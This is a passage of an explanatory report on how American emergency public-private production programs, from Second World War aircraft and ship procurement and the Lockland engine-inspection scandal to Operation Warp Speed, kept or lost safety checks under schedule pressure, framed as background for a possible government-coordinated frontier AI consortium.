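# How Emergency Public-Private Production Programs Handled Safety Under Speed Pressure

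## What were these programs, and how can one tell whether safety survived?

An emergency production program is a time-limited effort in which a government pays, directs or coordinates private firms to make something urgently needed. The best-known American ones date from the Second World War, when companies under government contract made aircraft, cargo ships and the material for the first atomic bombs. Later programs produced vaccines against polio, swine flu and COVID-19. In all of these programs, the people responsible for safety could delay work that was meant to be fast, for example by rejecting a part or holding back a lot of vaccine. Their experience is also relevant to a newer idea, that a state might coordinate a consortium (a body in which competing firms pool money, staff or research) to build frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI models of the day.

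### How a government buys speed

The simplest tool is the purchase commitment, a promise to buy goods that do not yet exist. In peacetime the US Navy advertised its needs, opened sealed bids and gave the contract to the lowest responsible bidder, who posted a bond. According to *Industrial Mobilization and Material Procurement*, a chapter of the Navy's administrative history, this method stopped working in 1940 because private firms could not risk a fixed price on large ships and aircraft or pay for the plants to build them. On 28 June 1940 Congress let the Navy negotiate such contracts and finance the facilities itself. The government was also allowed that June to advance up to 30 percent of a contract's cost so that a firm could buy land and equipment, according to Bokel and Clark's *Acquisition in World War II*. Twenty days after the attack on Pearl Harbor, *Executive Order 9001* (Roosevelt,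 1941) removed that limit for the War Department, the Navy Department and the Maritime Commission, and let them contract without advertising, competitive bidding or bonds.

Most contractors then worked for their costs plus a fixed fee. Roosevelt's order capped the fee at 7 percent of the estimated cost. Gropman, in *Mobilizing U.S. Industry in World War II*, puts the usual fee at 5 percent and the Army Air Forces' at 4. Such a contract gives a firm little reason to hold costs down. It should also weaken the motive to pass off a bad part, since the government pays for the scrap and the fee stays the same. But plant managers with delivery schedules to meet had reasons besides money to keep production moving.

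The federal government made a similar bargain with vaccine makers in 2020. It took on financial risk so that some companies could manufacture in bulk while their clinical trials were still running, according to *Operation Warp Speed* (2021), a review by GAO, Congress's audit agency. This is called at-risk manufacturing, and overlapping stages that normally follow one another is called concurrency.

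A priority rating moves an order for materials such as steel or reagents to the front of a supplier's queue, but it does not change the specification or the inspection. Other customers have to wait, and some firms suffer for it. When Nelson (1942), the head of war production, reported to the Senate on the system that February, his report covered the protection of businesses that material shortages had disrupted. The Defense Production Act still authorizes priority ratings, and by December 2020 officials had placed them on 18 supply contracts for COVID-19 vaccine companies.

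Sometimes the government builds and owns the factory and hires a firm to run it. The firm avoids the risk of owning an idle plant when the emergency ends, and the government takes on the plant's hazards as well as buying its output. In pooled research, competing firms jointly pay for work that none wants to fund alone, and each can use the results.

### Who bought and who inspected in wartime

The press called Donald Nelson, a Sears executive, the "dictator of the economy" when Roosevelt made him chairman of the War Production Board in January 1942. His formal powers came close to that description. According to Gropman, the chairman had general direction of war procurement and production, set priorities for construction, and allocated vital materials and production facilities. The Board could also compel any producer in the country to accept war orders and could requisition property. Eight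 days after founding the Board, Roosevelt (1942) added in *Executive Order 9040* that the chairman's decisions "shall be final."

Nelson nevertheless left the buying to the agencies that already did it. In March and April 1942 he issued two orders that handed the armed services the power over priorities and the right to clear military contracts before they were signed. Senate investigators later faulted him for this. Gropman is less sure that Nelson had a choice, since the services would have fought any civilian who tried to buy their weapons for them. One of Nelson's own reasons, which bears on safety as well as politics, was that many of the Board's staff came from the industries that made the weapons and would have been buying from their former employers. Some were "dollar-a-year men," who, as the U.S. Senate Historical Office's *Special Committee to Investigate the National Defense Program*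 describes, took a token wage from the government while large corporations went on paying their salaries.

The Board kept control of raw materials. Under the Controlled Materials Plan, in full operation from July 1943, officials divided copper, aluminum and steel every quarter among fourteen claimant agencies (U.S. Naval Institute, 1943). These included the War and Navy Departments and the Maritime Commission, and the armed services distributed the metal to their main contractors as they saw fit. Nelson therefore had a form of stop authority, and he used it to halt civilian automobile production. The last civilian car of the war left the line on 10 February 1942. But his authority covered only what factories made, and the service that ordered an aircraft engine decided whether it met its specification.

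In a separate order, Roosevelt named the Board among six agencies that could inspect plants and audit books. The order's stated aims were to prevent unreasonable profits, waste and inflation, so this power was financial and did not oblige the Board to test the goods.

Seven technical services and an air command each bought goods for the Army. In the Navy, bureaus that specialized in particular goods did the purchasing, and a separate Material Inspection Service inspected everything they bought, according to *Analytical Research on Unified Procurement* (Tyler, 1948), an Army colonel's staff-college study. The study recommended the Navy's system as the model for all the services. By tradition, inspectors on the Navy's competitive contracts had to carry out every test the contract called for, even when nobody doubted the contractor's good faith. Naval inspectors did not answer to the factory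 manager, but a few levels up they answered to a department that badly wanted the goods.

The War Production Board closed on 3 November 1945, according to the National Archives' *Guide to Federal Records*, and the Civilian Production Administration took over its remaining work.

### The other six programs

Congress created the Maritime Commission in 1936 to rebuild the merchant fleet. Between 1941 and 1945, the Commission paid private shipyards, many of them new, to build some 2,700 Liberty ships, cargo vessels designed to be cheap, quick to build and simple to operate. Its inspectors worked in the yards alongside surveyors from the American Bureau of Shipping, a private society that certifies hulls, and either group could reject bad work. The Commission kept the power to halt the whole program, and it also set the delivery schedule.

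The Manhattan Project ran from 1942 to 1946 and made the first atomic bombs. The Army paid for the work. Firms such as DuPont and Tennessee Eastman ran government-owned plants that produced plutonium and enriched uranium, and the University of California ran the weapons laboratory at Los Alamos. General Leslie Groves, the Army engineer in command, was responsible for both the schedule and safety. His superiors could have stopped the work, but no outside regulator had the authority to do so.

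The polio vaccine of 1955 fits the definition more loosely, because a charity paid for much of the early work. The National Foundation for Infantile Paralysis financed the 1954 field trial and ordered doses before the vaccine was licensed, while federal grants for vaccination came only in August 1955. Drug companies, including Eli Lilly and Cutter Laboratories, made the vaccine. The federal government licensed it on 12 April 1955, and the Public Health Service's Laboratory of Biologics Control cleared each lot for release and could hold doses back.

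In early 1976 a soldier at Fort Dix, New Jersey, died of a swine influenza that health officials feared might cause a pandemic like that of 1918. President Gerald Ford proposed vaccinating the whole country, and Congress voted $135 million. Four manufacturers made the vaccine, and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had authority over its release. Vaccination began on 1 October, and federal health officials suspended it on 16 December after reports of a paralyzing illness in people who had received the shot.

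Operation Warp Speed, announced on 15 May 2020, was a partnership between the Department of Health and Human Services and the Department of Defense. Its goal was 300 million doses of COVID-19 vaccine, with the first available by January 2021, and the two departments had committed about $13 billion by the end of 2020. Six vaccine companies took part. None could distribute a dose to the public without a license or an emergency use authorization from the FDA. An emergency use authorization permits the use of an unapproved product, or a new use of an approved one, during a declared emergency. The FDA is part of the Department of Health and Human Services, so the regulator and one of the program's two sponsors had the same cabinet secretary.

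SEMATECH is unusual among the seven programs. Fourteen American chipmakers founded it in 1987 because they feared Japanese competition, not because of a war or epidemic. For its first years, the Defense Department's research agency contributed about $100 million a year, which the members matched. The members wanted the consortium to develop better methods of making chips, which each would then use in its own plants. SEMATECH had no goods to deliver, so government buyers had nothing to inspect and regulators had no batches to hold. The members and the research agency could end a project, and ordinary workplace and environmental regulators kept their powers over the plants. SEMATECH is included here because it is the only one of the seven in which rivals pooled their research in a standing organization with public money, which is roughly what people mean by an AI consortium.

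### Whose safety, and what counts as survival

Safety here includes protecting the people who use a product (product safety), the people who make it (worker safety), and others exposed to the work or its waste (public safety). Good results in one do not imply good results in the others. A shell can be free of defects even if the worker who filled it was breathing poison. The plutonium from Hanford, the project's site in Washington State, worked as intended, but radioactive waste from the site is still a public hazard.

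Quality assurance consists of the tests, records and inspections that show a product was made as specified, and it mainly protects the user. An independent check is, more narrowly, a test or review by someone who is not responsible for meeting the production schedule. GAO reports that Warp Speed officials asked for 16 Defense Department personnel to serve as quality control staff at two vaccine sites until the manufacturers could hire their own. These personnel may have done careful work, but they were not an independent check because their department helped sponsor the program and shared its deadline.

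A safety check survived the pressure for speed if its rule stayed in force, someone outside the production line applied it, and it delayed or stopped something when necessary.

Executive Order 9001 shows why the rules alone are not enough to tell whether safety survived. When Roosevelt signed it, competitive bidding and performance bonds immediately stopped being compulsory checks on contractors. The same order kept in force the Walsh-Healey Act, a 1936 law on government contracts that covers wages and hours and also forbids work in hazardous conditions. A worker in a munitions plant thus had the same protection on paper in 1942 as in 1940. The text of the order does not show whether an inspector ever came to that plant, or whether the plant changed anything afterwards.

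The requirement that a check actually delay or stop something is the hardest to apply, because one has to know in hindsight that there was a defect or danger to find. If nothing went wrong and nobody halted anything, the check should be considered untested rather than successful. A stoppage doesn't prove good judgment, since officials can halt a sound product, but it does prove that somebody had the power to stop something and was willing to use it despite the schedule.

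### What the cases cannot show

These seven programs are not a random sample. All are American, and historians remember them because they were enormous or because they succeeded or failed publicly. Dozens of smaller wartime contracts for boots or radio tubes might lead to different conclusions. The cases can show how safety checks fail and that they can hold under severe pressure, but not how often either happens or how much of the harm would have occurred at an ordinary pace.

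The records are also uneven. An inspector who rejects a bad casting leaves only a slip of paper that somebody later throws out, while a casting that kills a crew leads to hearings, lawsuits and books. Thousands of Americans wrote to the Senate's wartime investigators, the Truman Committee, after its chairman asked for reports of irregularities, but people whose plants were running properly had no reason to write. The records therefore make wartime inspection look worse than it probably was. Secrecy has the opposite effect. Executive Order 9001 put confidential contracts in a separate report to the president and exempted them from publication, so the programs with the least outside scrutiny also left the thinnest public record of their mistakes. A clean record is therefore weaker evidence of safety for the Manhattan Project than for a vaccine program, where doctors across the country could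 report a sick child.

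## How did the programs save time?

An emergency program can save time by spending money, cutting out waiting, or dropping a check. Spending money usually doesn't affect safety. If a government backs six vaccines and four fail, it wastes a great deal of money, but nobody receives a failed vaccine as long as a regulator can still refuse it. The same is true of building a factory before anyone knows whether its product works. New factories do add a hazard, however, because companies can buy equipment faster than they can train staff, as managers at the Emergent vaccine plant in Baltimore found in 2021.

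Cutting out waiting is harmless when nobody was using the time, as with priority ratings for materials. In a rolling review, a regulator still reads the whole application but starts on each part as it arrives. Overlapping the phases of a clinical trial is riskier because researchers normally use the months between phases to study the results. Dropping a check affects safety directly, although the harm depends on whether the check would have found a problem.

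### Factories before results

In the summer of 1940, a dispute over profits and taxes nearly stopped American aircraft procurement. *Expansion of Aircraft Production*, a chapter of the official history *The Army Air Forces in World War II*, reports that seven weeks after Congress voted $400 million for 4,000 planes, the War Department had signed contracts for 33 of them. Manufacturers refused to accept a new 8 percent limit on profits, and they wanted to write off new plants against tax in five years instead of sixteen to twenty, in case the emergency was short. Congress agreed to both demands in October.

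The government eventually paid almost 90 percent of the cost of expanding and converting the industry, and the new capacity was nearly complete before the country had been at war for a year. None of this required skipping inspections. The Army took a larger technical risk at Hanford, where DuPont began building full-size reactors while physicists were still working out how the reactors would behave.

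### Operation Warp Speed against the usual timetable

A new vaccine normally takes about ten years or longer to develop, according to GAO's *Vaccine Development*. Researchers identify a candidate, test it in cells and animals, and then test it in people. A phase 1 trial usually has fewer than 100 healthy volunteers and tests mainly for side effects. Phase 2 enrolls up to a few hundred people and phase 3 up to several thousand, to test whether the vaccine works and gather more safety data. The FDA then reviews the results and the manufacturing process. The first phase 1 trials of COVID-19 vaccines began in March 2020, phase 3 trials began in July, and Americans received the first authorized doses on 14 December.

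Warp Speed officials wanted vaccine candidates with good early data that could enter phase 3 between July and November 2020. The makers also had to show that they could reliably produce more than 100 million doses by mid-2021. *Federal Coronavirus 2019 Response* (Perna, 2021), Senate testimony by the program's chief operating officer, describes a plan to back two candidates on each of four platforms, which are reusable methods of making vaccines against different diseases. Officials ultimately supported six candidates on three platforms, and two of those platforms had never yielded a licensed vaccine. None of the three required researchers to grow the virus itself, which GAO notes saved time and avoided a safety hazard.

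Perna, an Army general, led the program with Moncef Slaoui, a former head of research at the drug company GlaxoSmithKline. Health agencies provided vaccine expertise, and the Defense Department provided about 100 service members and civilians, including logistics experts who worked inside the factories. In BioCentury's *Slaoui on Warp Speed's successes, limitations and lessons* (2021), Slaoui said the government took 80 or 100 percent of the financial risk for five of the six companies. The government also had the final say on the details of their trials. The people under the most pressure to finish quickly therefore helped design the tests, so the FDA's separate decision on each vaccine became more important.

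About $8.8 billion of the roughly $13 billion committed by the end of 2020 went through other transaction agreements, which are flexible contracts that the government and a company negotiate for a particular project. Most federal procurement rules don't apply to these agreements, so work can begin sooner, much as it did under the Navy's negotiated contracts in 1940. The government gave up some checks on its spending, but the FDA kept its full power to refuse a vaccine.

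Companies began overlapping stages as early as animal testing. At least three of the six started phase 1 human trials before finishing certain animal studies of safety and efficacy. They relied on results from other vaccines made on the same platform, or ran the animal studies alongside the human trials, and some of the animal studies were still going in January 2021. One company cited more than ten earlier toxicology studies of its platform, none of which had raised a safety concern. Those studies are good evidence about the platform but weaker evidence about a new vaccine, because the immune response also depends on the particular viral protein.

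One company skipped the search for the lowest effective dose and accepted that it might give people a higher dose than they needed. Officials at one company told GAO that they might normally spend six months reviewing phase 2 data, and would meet the FDA about their plans, before starting phase 3. In 2020 they took three weeks. Every company that had started phase 3 by January 2021 had done so before completing phase 1. But all six companies had first collected safety and antibody data from a small number of volunteers, as they normally would.

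The phase 3 trials were much larger than usual, with 30,000 to 50,000 participants each. Officials used disease forecasts to choose the locations, and companies prepared the sites while still applying to begin phase 1. In a large trial in a place where a virus is spreading, enough people fall ill within months to show whether the vaccine works. The large trials also produced more safety data than slower, smaller ones would have. But following even 50,000 people for two months cannot reveal a harm that appears in the sixth month, so the FDA had to set rules on how much follow-up was enough.

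Full-scale manufacturing normally begins after approval. Warp Speed paid for it while the vaccines were in animal studies or very early trials, and shipments began within 24 hours of authorization. Output still fell far short of the forecasts. In May 2020 Slaoui had predicted a few hundred million doses by the end of the year, but Perna reported a little over 20 million delivered. One factory waited 4 to 12 weeks for supplies that used to arrive within a week, and management posts were hard to fill. Slaoui told BioCentury in January 2021 that vaccination was running at a third to a half of the planned rate, even though the program had shipped states as many doses as they asked for.

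### When is it worth making doses that may be thrown away?

Suppose that six candidates each have an independent 30 percent chance of success. The chance that all six fail is 0.7<sup>6</sup>, or about 12 percent, so the chance that at least one succeeds is about 88 percent. Testing the six one after another would give the same chance, but if each test took a year, the first success might not come until the sixth year.

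Suppose that early manufacturing costs $1 billion per candidate and brings vaccination forward by three months if at least one works. On average 4.2 of the six candidates fail, so the expected waste is $4.2 billion. The chance that at least one works is 0.88, so the expected saving is 0.88 × 3, or about 2.6 months. Early manufacturing is therefore worth the money if vaccinating people a month sooner is worth more than about $1.6 billion.

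Paying for early doses was clearly worth the risk in the COVID-19 pandemic. About 449,000 Americans had died by early February 2021, roughly 37,000 a month over the previous year. If earlier vaccination prevented only a tenth of those deaths, the government would pay a little over $400,000 for each life saved. American agencies commonly value a life at around $10 million when they assess regulations, so the early doses would be worth buying even at ten times the cost.

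The calculation's weak point is its assumption that the vaccines would succeed or fail independently. All six Warp Speed vaccines taught the immune system to recognize the same spike protein, and if that had been the wrong target, all six would have failed. If the two candidates on each platform always succeeded or failed together, the program would have had only three independent chances, and the probability of at least one success would drop to 1 − 0.7<sup>3</sup>, about 66 percent. The calculation also assumes that someone can recognize a bad vaccine and is willing to discard a large stockpile of it.

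### The B-29 and the cost of not waiting

A program that runs stages concurrently can't learn from one stage before starting the next. The Army Air Corps ordered more than 1,500 B-29 bombers before the first one flew, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The B-29's Battle of Kansas* (2012). The aircraft had a pressurized cabin, remotely controlled guns and a powerful engine, the Wright R-3350, that its maker had neglected in favor of established models.

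Ortensie's *FLASHBACK*, an Air Force historian's account of the program, reports that the engines often failed or caught fire in test flights in late 1942. On 18 February 1943 a fire spread from two engines into the wings of the second prototype, which crashed into a meat-packing plant in Seattle. The crash killed everyone on board, as well as nineteen people in the plant and a fireman. Investigators found that the engines were defective and the manufacturer's quality control was unacceptable. The first production aircraft still came off the line that July.

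The Army kept assembly lines moving by sending finished aircraft to modification centers, where workers made the changes that the factory had not. The first center opened in January 1942, and the Army eventually used 28, with more than 45,000 employees at the peak, according to *The Production Record*, another chapter of the official history. Much of this work was useful regardless of haste, because different theaters of war needed different equipment, such as protection against desert sand or arctic cold, and it made sense to build one standard bomber and adapt it later. But the centers also fixed faults in the B-29, which was produced hastily and, in effect, got its service testing in combat.

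By January 1944 the factories had turned out 97 B-29s, but only 16 were serviceable. Workers in Kansas worked outdoors that winter, often below freezing, to replace rudders and resolder thousands of electrical connections. They had 150 aircraft ready by mid-April. By May, B-29s had crashed 29 times, and the Army's flight safety office attributed 14 of those crashes directly to engine systems. Army engineers blamed some burned valves on faulty material, which they linked to pressure on the contractor to deliver. Engine trouble brought down more B-29s than the Japanese did, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine.

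As the modification centers turned to the B-29, new B-24 bombers piled up in parking areas around the country, and by January 1945 more than 900 were waiting, according to General Aviation News's *Production miracles built the American air armada in World War II* (2020).

The official historians argue that before 1944 the Army could not have substantially reduced the burden of modification without unacceptable delays in production. This is plausible for bombers whose designs already worked, but less so for the first B-29s. General Henry Arnold, who commanded the Army Air Forces, rushed them to Asia because Roosevelt had promised China that they would bomb Japan by the spring of 1944. The raids from China did little damage. The more effective campaign came later from the Mariana Islands, where the bomber force began setting up only in October 1944. A few more months of engine testing might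 therefore have done little military harm, although the planners could not be sure of that at the time.

### Why concurrency worked better for mine-resistant vehicles

In 2007 the Pentagon began buying large numbers of mine-resistant, ambush-protected (MRAP) vehicles, armored trucks meant to protect troops from roadside bombs. These bombs caused about three quarters of casualties in Iraq and Afghanistan, according to GAO's *Rapid Acquisition of Mine Resistant Ambush Protected Vehicles* (2008). The Marine Corps had already bought some MRAPs from a single supplier. It then ordered four test vehicles from each of nine companies. It dropped one company that could not deliver in time and another whose vehicles did not meet the minimum requirements.

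The first tests began in March 2007 and covered blast protection and basic road performance. Endurance tests of up to 12,000 miles per vehicle ran alongside production, as did operational tests, in which troops drove the vehicles on simulated missions. Operational testing had barely begun when Young (2007), a senior Pentagon official, told Congress in November that the department had 8,815 vehicles on order.

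Most vehicles met the blast requirement in the first phase. But the road tests found shortcomings in reliability, handling and safety in every company's vehicles, and there was a risk that some fixes would require changes to thousands of vehicles already delivered. The government also accepted more than 100 vehicles from two companies but never sent them to the troops.

Even so, *Defense Acquisitions* (Sullivan, 2009), testimony by a GAO director, called the program successful. Army evaluators rated all the variants survivable in combat, with limits on where and how troops could use them. The testimony credited much of the program's success to its use of proven technology, which is the main difference from the B-29. Testing during production is less dangerous when there is less left to learn, and a heavy truck made largely from existing components had fewer unexpected problems than a new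 aircraft engine. The Marines also tested first for the danger that was killing people and left most of the driving problems for later.

The lack of a contract delayed the vehicles more than testing did. About 33 months passed between the commanders' request in February 2005 and the first operational capability in October 2007. For 21 of those months there was no contract for the vehicles, partly because the Marine Corps had first chosen to put more armor on its existing Humvees.

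### Was money the only thing at risk?

Perna told the Senate that Warp Speed had accelerated vaccines "without curtailing the critical steps" that science and regulation required, and he stressed the financial risk to the government. A stronger claim is that the speed came only from financial risk.

This is largely true of backing several candidates, preparing trial sites early and manufacturing before approval. Two vaccine companies told GAO that they normally work in sequence partly to avoid paying for an expensive late trial before they know whether the vaccine is promising. Some of the usual ten years therefore protects investors more than patients. Companies could also take the financial risk themselves. Pfizer developed one of the first two authorized vaccines with its own resources, although Slaoui said the government's promise to buy doses gave the company a reason to take the risk.

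But the claim fails for the three-week data review, the unfinished animal studies and the skipped search for a lower dose. In each case a company went ahead knowing less about its vaccine than it normally would, and volunteers bore part of the risk. GAO did not link any injury to these choices, which is reassuring, but the companies could not have known the outcome when they made them.

Financial risk explains only part of the speed. Scientists had spent years developing the vaccine platforms and had already studied a related coronavirus, and the pandemic was spreading fast enough for trials to produce results within months. A program without those advantages could spend just as much and still take far longer.

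## What happened when wartime inspectors objected to bad parts?

Wright Aeronautical, whose engines caught fire in the first B-29s, also made a smaller engine, the R-2600, at a new plant in Lockland, Ohio. In January 1943, some Army inspectors there told the Truman Committee, which investigated war production for the Senate, that the plant was delivering bad engines to the government. The evidence taken by the Senate, the Army and a court-martial shows in some detail what happened when inspection interfered with the production schedule.

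### How the Army inspected engines

Company inspectors did most of the checking. The Army also had inspectors in the plant, under an officer called the resident representative. That officer was under the inspection chiefs of the local procurement district and of the Materiel Command, which bought the Army's aircraft.

As output grew, the Army gave Lockland an "A" rating. This made the company chiefly responsible for inspection and left a small Army staff to make spot checks, according to Air Technical Service Command's *Case History of R-2600 Engine Project Lockland Investigation* (1945). The Senate committee accepted that such a rating made sense for a company that had proved it could do good work. But Lockland received the rating while a highly regarded inspector ran the company's inspection department, and the plant kept it after he left soon afterwards.

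The Army officers who supervised inspection belonged to a command that had to deliver aircraft. *The Army Air Forces in World War II* records that the Air Corps warned manufacturers as early as May 1940 that engines could become the main bottleneck. Wright contracted that year to deliver 1,000 of the new engines a month, according to *Meeting the Need for Skilled Workers in a New Airplane Engine Plant*, a wartime training bulletin. By April 1943 the monthly target was 1,800. A HistoryNet account of Curtiss-Wright, the parent company, describes a plant with poorly trained workers, too few experienced engineers and supervisors, and specifications that kept changing.

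### What happened to inspectors who said no

An Army inspector at Lockland could reject a part, but the company could appeal to the inspector's supervisor, to a technical adviser or to Wright Field, the Army's aircraft procurement center in Dayton. According to HistoryNet, every appeal succeeded, so a rejection stood only if the company didn't appeal. According to the U.S. Senate Historical Office, one inspector who protested about rough bearings told the Senate that the response was "during war time we couldn't be too choosey."

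Wright also limited what the inspectors could discover. It refused to let them use its precision instruments, saying they lacked the training, so they could only look for visible faults. One of those instruments measured the hardness of gears. A gear tooth that is too soft wears down, and one that is too brittle can snap. It was an open secret that the company faked the hardness tests. Army inspectors also could not stamp a part as rejected, because Wright wanted to sell its rejects to commercial and foreign customers. An unmarked reject could easily end up back in an engine, and employees described managers deliberately losing the paperwork that identified bad parts.

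Inspectors who kept objecting risked their jobs. According to the committee, as quoted in TIME's *Truman v. a Giant* (1943), the Air Forces transferred inspectors who "absolutely refused to accept material which they knew to be faulty." Supervisors threatened to transfer others unless they accepted engines leaking gasoline. One inspector who wrote an honest report on the plant was immediately barred from all Wright factories. Some Army officials considered it "insubordination" to write to elected officials about such problems.

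### The Senate and the Army investigate

The committee first passed the complaints to the company and the Army Air Forces. The company found little wrong and blamed petty quarrels over privileges and authority, and Brigadier General Bennett Meyers of the Army Air Forces reported that nothing was wrong. In April a subcommittee held hearings in Cincinnati. The committee took 1,300 pages of testimony in all.

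Robert Lovett, the Assistant Secretary of War for Air, then sent a board to Lockland. Some of its members were to check whether the Senate's witnesses had told the truth. The board met at the plant on 9 April and by 17 April had reported "unsafe material" in engines ready to ship. It called the condition of many parts of the plant "a disgrace to the company and to the Air Forces."

On 22 April the Army cut Lockland's rating from A to B. It also ordered Wright to restore the original running time for new engines, which doubled the hours each one spent on a test stand. Inspectors had to trace and examine every engine the Army had received in the three months before 17 March. When they rechecked spare parts in May, they found about 30 percent outside blueprint tolerances.

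In its July report, the committee accused the company of causing the government to accept defective material by falsifying tests, destroying records and forging inspection reports. *Sen. Truman Hits Back at N.Y. Times* (Davis, 1943) lists other practices from the report, such as changing tolerances, skipping inspections and failing to separate bad parts from good ones.

More than a quarter of Lockland's engines had failed in at least one major part during a three-hour test run. The plant also ran a 150-hour test on randomly chosen engines, but none had completed it since 1941, and one broke down after 28 hours. The forged records were more dangerous than these failures, because workers could repair an engine that failed a test before it left the plant, but the forgeries hid which engines still needed repair.

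### How bad were the engines?

The company denied that it had ever sold products "known to the company" to contain defective or substandard parts. Under Secretary of War Robert Patterson said that the situation was much less sensational than the report suggested, that the Army had acted promptly, and that no engine "known to be defective" had gone into service. Both denials cover only known defects, and a company that falsifies its tests can ship a bad engine without knowing which one it is.

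Guy Vaughan, the president of Curtiss-Wright, asked the committee what was wrong with three engines that inspectors had pulled from their shipping crates. One lacked a locking wire on a gear, and another had corroded cylinders. The third had a broken gear tooth, and its magneto, which produces the ignition spark, did not work. Vaughan replied he did not consider these engines defective.

The Army's own inquiry was more measured. General William Knudsen, a former General Motors executive, found careless inspection, but he concluded that the evidence did not support the belief of some in the plant that many defective engines had been shipped. The committee dismissed this as "wishful thinking" and pointed out that Knudsen made his inspection after the company had learned of the worst complaints, which gave it months to clean up.

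*Lockland Investigation* (sithomas, 2023), a post on an engine historians' forum, transcribes some of the private papers of Arthur Nutt, a senior Wright engineer. In a handwritten note, Nutt called the report wrong and said its purpose was to help Truman become vice president. In a letter, he traced the scandal to one small gear. An Army inspector had rejected it because a drop of acid, used to etch the part number, had left a spot that was not on the drawing. The foreman took the gear to the chief Army inspector, who accepted it. The first inspector, whom Nutt described as constantly in trouble, was later transferred and complained to his congressman.

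Even in Nutt's version, a foreman went over an inspector's head and the inspector ended up at another plant, which is the pattern the committee described. The gear may have been fine, since inspectors can reject sound parts over trivial blemishes. But one inspector's resentment cannot explain the faked laboratory tests, which company technicians later admitted under oath.

The best evidence in the company's favor is the engines' service record. The Materiel Command followed engines built at Lockland between 18 January and 18 April 1943, before the reforms had taken effect, and found that they had flown an average of 669 hours each. Another 100 engines, built just before 18 April, averaged more than 775 hours of running. The Army judged both results satisfactory. These figures make it unlikely that most of Lockland's engines were dangerous. They are weaker evidence about the worst engines,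 because an average can be high despite a few early failures, and the Army had already traced and rechecked some of the engines.

Nobody knows whether the engines killed anyone. Truman said he had "no doubt a lot of kids in training planes have been killed," and a profile of the committee by the Levin Center, which studies congressional oversight, repeats the charge as fact. According to HistoryNet, deaths are almost certain, but no one could tie a particular crash to a faulty R-2600, and the engine never powered a training plane. Wartime crashes had so many causes that a bad gear would have been hard to identify in the wreckage.

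### Who was punished?

In July 1943 the Justice Department sued Wright and eight of its officers for damages, but it never pursued the suit. The committee recommended that the government renegotiate all of Curtiss-Wright's contracts, but the government never did.

In April 1944 a court-martial tried three Army officers who had overseen inspection: Lieutenant Colonel Frank Greulich, the former inspection chief of the Materiel Command, and two majors, one from the procurement district and one from the plant. The Cincinnati Enquirer (1944) reported that company technicians admitted falsifying laboratory tests on a supervisor's orders. The court also heard that Army inspectors had passed parts they believed to be defective. An Army adviser on Wright engines said he had lost his job after company officials "wined and dined" him.

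The Cincinnati Enquirer's *Senators Called To Testify* reported that the defense planned to argue that inspectors had been able to complain at meetings. This argument is weakened by the fact that the officers who heard complaints were also granting the company's appeals. Greulich's lawyer conceded that production had overridden inspection, but said this was only because Army directives stressed production. If so, the officers had followed the priorities of the Army, which was now prosecuting them.

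The court found all three guilty of neglect of duty and cleared them of conspiracy and of making false statements to the committee. It sentenced them to dismissal from the service, subject to review. Truman later claimed to have sent generals to the military prison at Leavenworth, and HistoryNet says the three officers went there. This is probably wrong, since the reviewing officers could reduce the sentence of dismissal but not increase it.

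### Why did Lockland's output fall?

The Lockland plant completed 1,481 engines in April 1943, against a target of 1,800, and 829 in May, against a target of 1,700. The May shortfall would have supplied engines for more than 400 twin-engined bombers. TIME reported that by that summer production had fallen 85 percent from its March peak and was one-thirteenth of the plant's projected capacity. The head of the Navy's Bureau of Aeronautics accepted that the irregularities needed correcting, but protested that the lost production was out of proportion to them. The Navy's R-2600s were performing well in the South Pacific.

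Stricter inspection clearly caused some of the fall in production, as the Air Technical Service Command acknowledged. If the test stands were already in constant use, doubling each engine's time on them would by itself halve production, which is about the size of the shortfall in May.

Wright complained about the new demands, and General Branshaw of the Air Forces answered that the standards for accepting an engine had not changed. Both sides may have been sincere, since a tolerance that a plant has ignored for a year feels like a new rule when it is enforced.

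Inspection rules are harder to blame for what happened next. Output peaked in March, and May's output was at least 44 percent lower. The longer tests and the lower rating were already in force by then, and production kept falling through the summer. A shortage of trained inspectors probably made things worse. General Oliver Echols wrote in July that every rapidly growing aircraft plant had this problem. A plant that needs more inspection and can't find inspectors will slow down even if its parts are good.

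Fear may also have played a part. TIME reported rumors in the industry that undercover agents from the committee had terrified inspectors. An inspector who expects punishment for passing a bad part, and none for rejecting a good one, will reject too many. A *New York Times* reporter who visited Lockland concluded that the Senate's report had damaged morale. Truman replied that the company was holding back production to discredit the committee. Major Ainsley Stuart, an Army inspector at the plant, suspected something similar and told the company to drop its "attitude of stalling." But Truman and the Army both had reasons to blame the company, and neither offered proof that it was slowing production on purpose.

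The timing suggests that stricter inspection caused much of the spring drop, while the deeper summer drop had more to do with the shortage of inspectors and how managers and inspectors reacted to the scandal. The drop was temporary. The Cincinnati Post's *Engine Production at Wright "Way Up"*, published around the time of the court-martial, quoted two senators from the committee as saying that output had been rising since a hearing the previous August. They had an interest in saying so, and wartime secrecy kept them from giving figures. But the Materiel Command also judged Lockland's production and quality satisfactory in 1944. Evidently the plant could meet the stricter checks at a reasonable pace once it had time to adjust.

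### Faked tests on steel and cable

A steel mill tests a plate's strength by cutting a strip from it and pulling the strip until it breaks. The buyer usually sees only the results, so a mill can pass a weak plate by writing down a false number. Carnegie-Illinois, a U.S. Steel subsidiary, falsified test reports this way for ship steel at its Irvin Works near Pittsburgh.

*Keeping Watch on the Home Front*, from the Alumni Association of the University of Michigan, describes how the committee followed up the case. A senator asked the shipbuilder Henry Kaiser why a ship he had just completed had broken apart. Kaiser blamed steel from Carnegie-Illinois, though the steel may not have been the cause. Within hours, a committee investigator was on a plane to Pittsburgh. A foreman there met the investigator and two colleagues in his kitchen and showed them records of the faked tests.

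The mill's own inspectors had falsified the reports, according to another HistoryNet article on the committee. Random sampling would not have exposed them, because they cheated after the sample reached the laboratory. A Navy inspector who only read the paperwork would have found nothing wrong. To catch the fraud, an outsider had to repeat the test or persuade someone inside the mill to talk.

At Anaconda Wire and Cable, employees rigged tests to get faulty military cable past government inspectors. The Justice Department indicted the company and five employees in December 1942 for conspiring to defraud the government. The defective wire and cable was worth $6 million, according to Defense Media Network. Half of what Anaconda sent to the Soviet Union under Lend-Lease, the American military aid program, was defective. The Soviet government found the faults after delivery and made an official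 protest.

Davis, writing in a Trotskyist newspaper hostile to large companies, complained that Anaconda's sentence was suspended while a young welder in Baltimore got eighteen months in prison for some error in his work.

### Why the Truman Committee got results

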